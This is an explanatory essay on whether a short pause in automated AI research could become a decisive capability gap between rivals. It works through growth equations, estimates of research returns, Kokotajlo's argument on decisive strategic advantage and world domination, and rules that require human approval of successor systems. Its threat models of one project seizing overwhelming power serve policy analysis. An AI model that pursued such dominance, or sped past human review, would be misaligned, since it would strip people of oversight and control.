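# Could a few weeks of delay in automated AI research become a decisive capability gap?

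## Why might a few weeks matter so much?

Developers of artificial intelligence improve their systems by acquiring more and faster chips and by making software progress, which means gains from better algorithms, data, code and training methods on the same stock of chips. For most of the field's history, people did all the research behind software progress, but AI systems now do a good part of it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from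 a high-level prompt while people supervise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an automated "research intern" the same month and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Fully automated AI research would mean AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human labour. No company has reached that point, but many researchers expect progress to accelerate if one does. If so, a developer that stops for a few weeks, perhaps to wait for people to approve its next system, might fall behind by as much progress as used to take years.

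### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run a million copies of a system that does AI research about as well as a good human researcher. Some of the copies study their own system and find a way to get the same answers from half the computation. The developer installs the change, and the same chips now run two million copies. The developer's "software level" has doubled, meaning it gets twice as much AI work from a fixed stock of chips. The larger workforce then looks for the next saving. Other copies work on training methods, and the developer uses what they find to build a successor that does better research and needs less computation to run.

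A million copies is a cautious figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. It divides OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day by the half million or so tokens that a model produces on a research task of up to one working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

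A small version of the loop already exists. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average; in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that these factors depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they don't measure speed-ups of real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative than the factor of 52 itself.

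In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Current work concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories that take years to build. In a software intelligence explosion, software improvements alone keep AI progress accelerating, with no growth in chips or human staff.

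With a fixed stock of chips, the loop stalls unless AI improves in both efficiency and capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any extra researchers.

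Researchers disagree about how strongly the loop runs today. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next for years, and that attempts to have models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. Even if METR's estimate is right, a five-week stop would lose only as much progress as previously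 took ten weeks, which few would call decisive. The argument that a few weeks' delay could be decisive depends on a much larger acceleration that has yet to happen.

### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates.
2. A developer that stops for a few weeks gives up the progress those weeks would have brought at the accelerated pace.
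3. Its rivals do not stop.
4. The gap that opens is large enough for whoever is ahead to dominate the rest.

An example from Chan and colleagues shows how acceleration changes the effect of a delay. They take existing estimates of how much progress research effort produces, and assume that AI research becomes fully automated and that nothing else slows it down. The pace of progress then rises tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a five-week delay, an ordinary length for an official review, would lose about as much progress as a year produces today. Early in the process, when the pace is still close to today's, the same delay would lose little more than five weeks of progress at today's pace.

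The claim that rivals would carry on is about people's choices, and the evidence on it has shifted during 2026. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower pace but each stands to lose by slowing down alone. According to *When AI builds itself*, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Cheating on a pause would also be hard to detect, since a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he said "We can't pause" because China would not, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding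 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also judged China unlikely to join a pause.

Chinese developers openly pursue self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". But the same post reports that President Trump announced an agreement with Xi Jinping on "joint guardrails" for AI on November 20, shortly after the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slowing down, and neither government has given much detail about the guardrails. In the United States, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development on a single Saturday in September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).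 Rivals may well keep going, but it is no longer safe to assume they will.

By 2024, advocates of an American lead were arguing that every month of it would count and that a lead of mere months might decide a war. More recent authors are more guarded. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might strike or threaten to strike first. The most extreme version is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Anthropic, which wants the United States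 and its allies to stay well ahead, argues in *2028* (2026) that an advantage in chips compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead, but it expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

### Rules that require human approval

The argument matters most for rules that would make a developer wait for human review before training or deploying a successor system. In 2024, a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses that proposal and notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. It could mean a signature after an afternoon's reading or an examination lasting months, and the effects of waiting would differ accordingly.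 Related ideas include limiting how much capabilities may rise in a month, requiring pauses at set levels of capability, and having outsiders evaluate a system before its developer uses it internally.

Any such review adds human time to a process that otherwise runs at machine speed. Anthropic has had a mild version of this problem. As Claude produced more code, human code review became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. The effect of a delay depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes for an AI system to help build a better one and for the new one to start work. If the generation time is nine months, a three-week approval lengthens it by less than a tenth. If it has shrunk to three weeks, the same approval doubles the length of every generation, and a rival without the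 rule would complete two generations in the time of one.

Critics of the September 2026 slowdown proposals argued that slowing down would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is one example. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026).

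Yet most of the people who have described the dangers of a widening gap want more restraint. Ord lists the gap among the reasons that might justify restrictions on self-improvement, including enforced pauses. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want governments to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that staff at several labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to do this. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and concluded that developers must coordinate to slow the race.

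The heads of the two companies take a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) argues that not building the technology may simply hand it to authoritarian powers but that building it too fast is reckless, and he calls for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded that monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have "significant costs", but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The shared objection is to stopping alone. *When AI builds itself* observes that a pause by one lab would change the front-runner without producing the wider deliberation a pause is meant to allow, and Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This objection assumes that rivals continue, so it applies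 to a rule that binds one company or country but not to one that binds every serious competitor.

### A lead in time and a gap in capability

There are three arguments that a short pause need not do a developer so much harm, even if its rivals continue. First, research has diminishing returns, so each gain takes more effort than the last, and the feedback loop may slow down rather than speed up. Second, research needs experiments, and if a fixed stock of chips limits how many a developer can run, millions of extra AI researchers may add little. Third, followers can catch up by hiring a leader's staff, reading about or stealing its methods, or using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

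Both sides tend to talk about being "ahead" or "behind" without distinguishing a clock lead from a capability gap. A clock lead is the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. A capability gap is how many times higher the leader's software level is than the follower's at the same moment. The gap can grow while the clock lead stays the same, just as two cars that are speeding up may pass every signpost three seconds apart while the distance between them grows.

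The American lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is measured in calendar time. Ord's remark about a rival a few months behind concerns the gap in capability, which a calendar measure doesn't show. At today's pace, a follower three months behind has a somewhat older product. At ten times that pace, the same follower would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

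A developer that pauses for five weeks while research runs at ten times today's pace loses about a year of progress at today's rate. If it then resumes at the pace its rival kept up during the pause, it needs only five weeks, not a year, to reach the level the rival had when the pause ended. The rival will have advanced further by then, and the capability gap between them will have widened if progress is still accelerating or narrowed if progress has begun to slow.

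## How does a fixed delay become a growing or shrinking gap?

Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how the pace of research changes as the software improves. Most models of a software intelligence explosion describe this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in a theory of economic growth in which ideas become harder to find. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

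A is the software level, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software level rises. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the percentage growth that a given workforce can produce.

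Full automation connects E to A. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour is proportional to the software level, for gains in efficiency and in capability alike, while conceding that this is questionable for capability. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that depends, among other things, on the stock of chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, improvements still come, but at a falling rate.

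The literature calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define it as the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They illustrate it with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes even less time. The border between the two cases is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

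The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ−β. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the difference is 0.39. A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. In Jones's theory, λ is at most 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, the difference would be only 0.14, and progress would take about three and a half years to reach ten times today's pace, instead of 15 months.

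Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but they both equal 1.39 with these estimates only because β is close to 1. If β were 1.70, λ/β would be 0.82 and Ord's r would be 0.70.

### Why the clock lead stays the same

Suppose two developers have the same chips, λ and β, and neither can see the other's work. Both start from the same level, but one starts a time τ (tau) later.

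In the growth equation, the rate of progress depends only on the software level and some constants, not the date. A developer at a given level therefore progresses at the same pace whenever it gets there. The follower takes as long as the leader did to get from one level to the next and reaches each level exactly τ later, so its curve is the leader's curve shifted right by τ.

The clock lead is τ for any value of r, whether progress accelerates, stays steady or slows down. The same result holds without Jones's equation, as long as a developer's pace depends only on its own level. This includes Ord's models in which AI improves in separate generations instead of continuously.

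The capability gap can change even when the delay is fixed. The follower is always where the leader was a time τ ago, so the gap is the factor by which the leader's software has improved over the last τ. This factor equals e^(growth rate × τ), using the leader's average growth rate over that period. If r is 1, the growth rate is constant, and so is the gap. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises and the gap widens. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and the gap shrinks towards a factor of 1, where the two are equally capable.

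Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to economies. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same exponential rate. If the growth rate rises with size, and the two neither trade nor copy each other, the larger one pulls away. The essay plots an equation under which output eventually becomes infinite. By the time the larger economy reached that point, the smaller one would have grown by only a seventh. It would still be on the same path and would reach that point later.

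The assumption that the developers are identical matters a lot. If the follower has fewer chips, its c is smaller, so it takes longer to cover every stretch and the clock lead itself grows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates a similar case with three secretive laboratories. Only the leading laboratory's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and only just, and the three laboratories' capabilities gradually diverge.

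### Four weeks, worked through

Suppose τ is four weeks, or 0.92 months. Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If we treat this as today's pace, the growth rate is ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 per month.

Write s for λ−β and g for the leader's growth rate at the moment of comparison. To solve the growth equation, note that A^(−s) changes at a constant rate, −s·c. If the software level is 1 today and today's growth rate is g₀, then

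A(t) = (1 − s · g₀ · t)^(−1/s)

and dividing the leader's level by its level a time τ earlier gives

capability gap = (1 + s · g · τ)^(1/s)

As s approaches zero, which is the case r = 1, this becomes e^(g·τ).

At today's pace, g·τ is 0.154 × 0.92, or 0.142. With s = 0.39, the gap is 1.055^2.56, or 1.15, so the leader gets about 15% more research labour than the follower from the same chips.

The leader's software level must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.39), or about 370, for its pace to rise tenfold. That is eight and a half doublings, which take 15 months. By then g·τ is 1.42, and the gap is 1.55^2.56, or 3.1. The follower is still four weeks behind, but the leader now gets about three times as much research labour as the follower from the same chips.

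Putting the leader's current growth rate into the short formula e^(growth rate × τ) gives 4.1, which is too high because the leader was running at only 6.4 times today's pace four weeks earlier. Using its average over those four weeks, about eight times today's pace, gives 3.1 again.

If progress slows down instead, with s = −0.3, the leader's growth rate has halved by the time its software level has risen tenfold, since 10^(−0.3) is 0.50. Then g·τ is 0.071, and the gap is 0.979^(−3.33), or 1.07. The table compares the capability gap in the three cases as the leader improves, with a constant clock lead of four weeks.

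| Leader's software level (today = 1) | s = −0.3 (r ≈ 0.8) | s = 0 (r = 1) | s = 0.39 (r ≈ 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 2.09 |
| 370 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 3.09 |

The leader reaches the second row after about 22 months in the slowing case, 15 in the steady case and 10 in the accelerating one.

These figures depend on how one interprets the 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues treat it as the length of the whole first doubling, during which progress is already speeding up. Under that reading, today's pace is slightly slower, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 17 months, and the gap at that point is 2.75 instead of 3.1. The value of s matters far more, and the published estimates are consistent with r being above or below 1.

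The equation also can't hold indefinitely. With s = 0.39, it makes the software level infinite in less than 17 months, seven weeks after the leader reaches ten times today's pace. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, and that real research includes problems that people or machines must solve one after another. Gaps calculated for paces much above ten times today's therefore deserve little trust.

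Ord expects the acceleration to end in stages. Once developers can't shorten the generation time any further, growth settles into a steady exponential, much faster than today's, and later levels off as the software nears some ceiling. If two identical developers stayed four weeks apart throughout, the capability gap between them would widen while the generation time was falling, then hold steady, and finally close as both approached the same ceiling. The maximum size of the gap would depend on the growth rate during the fastest stage.

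The size of the capability gap also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is a logarithm of those odds. The same ambiguity applies to AI software. The model defines A by the research labour it supplies, so it is meaningful to say that the leader's software supplies three times as much, but the leader isn't necessarily three times as good at cyberattacks or chip design. A also combines efficiency and capability gains, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models separately. The clock lead doesn't depend on the units, because any sensible scale will put the two systems in the same order, and so the follower reaches the leader's present level on the same date whichever scale is used.

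### Two cars on a ramp

The difference between the two measures overturned an influential argument about AI and power. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo replied to people who expected AI to transform the world gradually, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects advancing together and none dominating. He accepted the premise of gradual change but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

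Kokotajlo began by arguing that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead then should be equivalent to a three-year lead if progress runs ten times faster, or about four months if it runs a hundred times faster.

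In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project either publishes or hoards its discoveries. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most hoarded discoveries has access to the most overall. It also makes new discoveries slightly faster than the others, and its hoard grows faster than theirs.

Kokotajlo did not think leaks would undo this. People would still do the leaking and spying, and they would not become ten or a hundred times faster at it. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a shortage of money would not force a project to sell its secrets, since investors and parent companies already funded AI laboratories through years of losses. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought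 a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy like Britain's, which had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home.

A few months later he found a mistake that none of his critics had noticed. His original post had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published around January 2021, and recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the best writing of 2019.

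The comparison with two accelerating cars comes from this correction. Kokotajlo represented the case in which every project hoards everything as identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, always three seconds apart. The distance between the cars represents the difference in the number of ideas. His model corresponds to r = 1 because a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the ideas it already has. The ratio between the two projects therefore stays constant while the difference grows.

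He then added a tailwind to represent public research that everyone can use. Suppose the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. The wind then supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

In the four-week example, with Kokotajlo's ten-to-ninety split, the leader's lead in ideas has grown by only about a quarter by the time it has ten times as many ideas as it began with. Both projects are then adding ideas roughly ten times as fast, so the follower can make up the lead in about three and a half days. The ratio of the leader's ideas to the follower's has fallen from 1.15 to about 1.02.

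Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. One reader replied that the flaw affected the timing but not the core claim. Kokotajlo agreed that the core claim still held and that a decisive advantage was still possible. But he thought the mistake had undone his main argument for it, and that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a lead shrinks automatically to the extent that many projects share in the progress. He made an exception for a company that did much of the research itself, and guessed that doing 30% of all strategically relevant research at the outset would probably be enough.

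The correction weakens the original argument less when there is no wind. If a lead stays at three years while progress becomes ten times faster, it ends up worth 30 years of progress at the old pace, which is all Kokotajlo's argument needed. Another reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his own model "a bit janky", and said there was probably a better one that tied the advantage directly to ideas. If capability decides a conflict, a constant lead in clock time should not reassure the follower, and the main question becomes how strong the wind is.

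### How strong the wind has to be

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower under a possible agreement to restrain AI, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. It distinguishes two quantities that are equal when neither developer learns from the other. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The catch-up time, or clock lead, is how long the leader could stop progressing and remain ahead. With diffusion, the follower can make the same progress faster than the leader did, so the catch-up time can be shorter than the calendar lag.

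A similar rule gives a threshold for copying in the four-week example. With s = 0.39, a leader that is 1% ahead grows 0.39% faster than the follower. At today's growth rate of 15.4% a month, that widens the gap by 0.06 of a percentage point each month, or 6% of its size. If the follower copies enough to close more than 6% of the gap a month, the gap shrinks even though r is well above 1. At ten times today's pace, the leader's faster growth would widen the gap by 60% a month, and the follower would have to copy ten times as fast to keep it from growing.

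So the gap depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with research. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, debated this in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that human engineers would take as long as ever to reverse-engineer a rival's product, and that a leader running at a hundred times normal speed would have made it obsolete by the time they finished. He also argued that spying would decline because hardly any people would know the secrets. Davidson replied that the follower would have AI systems of its own, and asked why invention should speed up more than copying, when the copier starts with clues.

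Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had similarly capable AI. Davidson agreed that a follower six months behind in a very fast explosion would have far weaker AI to copy with, though it could recover once progress fizzled out. On this view, copying helps the follower less as the capability gap grows. A four-week delay would hardly hamper the follower's copying if it left a 1.15-fold gap, but it might if it left the follower with a third of the leader's research labour.

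### Choosing when to stop

Suppose two identical developers are level, with no wind, and one stops completely for four weeks, then resumes where it left off. It would be four weeks behind whether it stopped in the first month or the fourteenth, but the capability gap when it resumed would be very different. With s = 0.39, the rival would be about 1.15 times ahead after a stop at today's pace, and about three times ahead after a stop that ended as the rival reached ten times today's pace.

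When the rival reaches ten times today's pace, the developer that stopped in the first month is also 3.1-fold behind. The gap at any moment depends on the length of the delay and the pace at that moment, not on when the delay happened. Stopping early is therefore better in the long run only if something closes the gap in the meantime, such as copying or public research. If r is below 1, the gap left by an early stop fades on its own.

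All this assumes a complete stop. A developer that continues half its research for eight weeks loses four weeks of clock time, the same as if it had stopped completely for four.

A leader that wants to slow down for safety without being overtaken can delay for no longer than its clock lead. *Slowing AI*, a short essay on the timing of such efforts, points out that a laboratory that uses up its lead now can't use it later. *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader saves its whole lead for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced systems to study. If China were two years behind at that point, the West could pause for just under two years and still be first.

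The time a leader can afford to pause should be measured in clock time. In the four-week example, even with three times its rival's research labour, the leader could stop for only four weeks before its rival drew level. *Pause For Thought* acknowledges that the leader may not know when the dangerous moment is close or how large its lead is. The size of the lead would be harder to judge during rapid acceleration, because even an observer who could measure the capability gap accurately would need to know the follower's current pace to convert it into weeks.

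Unlike a single stop, a review that a developer must repeat for every new generation adds to the clock lead each time. Ten four-week reviews put the developer 40 weeks behind a rival that had none. The reviews also set a minimum generation time. Ord shows that a feedback loop that never takes less than some minimum time can't outrun one that always takes exactly that minimum. If each generation improves the software by the same factor, a developer that waits four weeks every time can eventually grow no faster than a steady exponential rate, while a rival with no such rule can keep accelerating until it reaches its own minimum generation time.

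## Are the returns to AI research high enough for progress to accelerate?

A four-week delay leads to a widening capability gap only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so every estimate of r comes from years in which people did nearly all the research. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of their ranges include values below 1.

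### How researchers estimate r

The simplest method compares two growth rates. Suppose that research effort and the software level both grew at steady percentage rates over some period. In Jones's equation, extra effort speeds progress up, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If progress was steady, the two effects must have cancelled out, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the software level. Rearranging gives

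r = λ/β = (growth rate of the software level) / (growth rate of research effort)

If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every nine, then over three years the workforce doubles three times and efficiency doubles four times. The value of r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of researchers, is therefore 4/3, or about 1.33. Progress doesn't accelerate during those three years, because companies don't hire faster when their software improves. Using 1.33 to forecast automated research requires assuming that AI researchers will get the same returns as the people they replace.

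The software level has no natural unit, so most studies track how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They measure research effort by counting people, papers or tests.

### Estimates from chess, vision and language

The best data come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement, and measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible.

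Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant in any of them. Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress for each field, covering several years, and used the number of people publishing on the subject as a proxy for effort. It therefore gave the chess result more weight, though improving a chess program may not be much like building a language model. The same kind of analysis gave a median of only 0.25 for the whole US economy, so returns in software seem to be unusually high.

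Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later settled on 1.2, based on evidence from computer vision.

The accelerating case in the four-week example is based on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers, and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with almost anything from progress fading rapidly to accelerating explosively.

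| Study | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by combining OpenAI's staff with its computing power. That input grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. Their estimates for the same technology therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on how they measured research effort.

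### Two ceilings on automated research

All these studies summarise AI progress in a single number, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore models capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, separately from efficiency, its output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

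In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. People must do the tasks that AI can't. Both the number of people and the stock of chips running the AI researchers stay fixed.

Research output then has two ceilings. One is the total supply of labour, human and artificial, which can rise only through efficiency because the chips are fixed. The other comes from the tasks that only people can do. If h is the share of those tasks and σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, research output can never exceed

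(what the people could produce alone) × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, if a tenth of the tasks still need people, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise output to only about 370 times what the people could produce alone. If only a twentieth of the tasks need people, the ceiling is about six times higher.

Tadepalli defines the returns for each ceiling in the same way as r, as the number of times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Output has to stay below both ceilings, so in the long run the one that rises more slowly limits output. If the returns for either ceiling are below 1, progress eventually slows, however high the returns for the other.

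To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli pools four measures of how fast AI has become cheaper to train or run. Half the weight goes to the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The other measures come from language-model training, image recognition and experiments that retrained older model designs. Together, the four measures imply that efficiency doubles about every nine months. Staff at the leading companies has doubled in slightly under ten months, so the estimated efficiency returns are 1.07.

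The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He converts longer horizons into a share of research tasks using the times that skilled professionals took on 96 of METR's test tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, so doubling research effort raises the human ceiling about elevenfold.

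The capability figure is less certain than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so they give little information about research projects that last for months. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution of task lengths from one hour upwards instead of four, the estimated capability returns would have been about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. The 95% interval for the return is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. The median capability return is 2.01, well below the baseline estimate of 3.45, because some inputs could plausibly be much lower than their baseline values but not much higher. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both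 in the remaining 7%.

The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli stresses. A more robust result is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. At the baseline estimates, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

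The model omits the computing power that experiments need. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, which may understate its contribution. Finally, it assumes that people always do some of the tasks. Full automation would remove the limit set by human work, and whether progress accelerates would then depend only on the efficiency returns. These exceed 1 in 56% of the simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that full automation needs a different model.

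### Errors in both directions

The pace of software progress is the most uncertain input to any estimate of r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares studies of this pace in language models, and their error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r assumed about threefold. Because r compares numbers of doublings, and tenfold is about twice as many doublings as threefold, using the higher figure roughly doubles r.

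One reason to expect the higher figure is that most studies measure pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They largely miss post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. A single post-training technique has often improved a model by the same amount as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training computation. Early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. But developers can tune models to do well on the tests used to measure progress, which would make progress look faster than it is.

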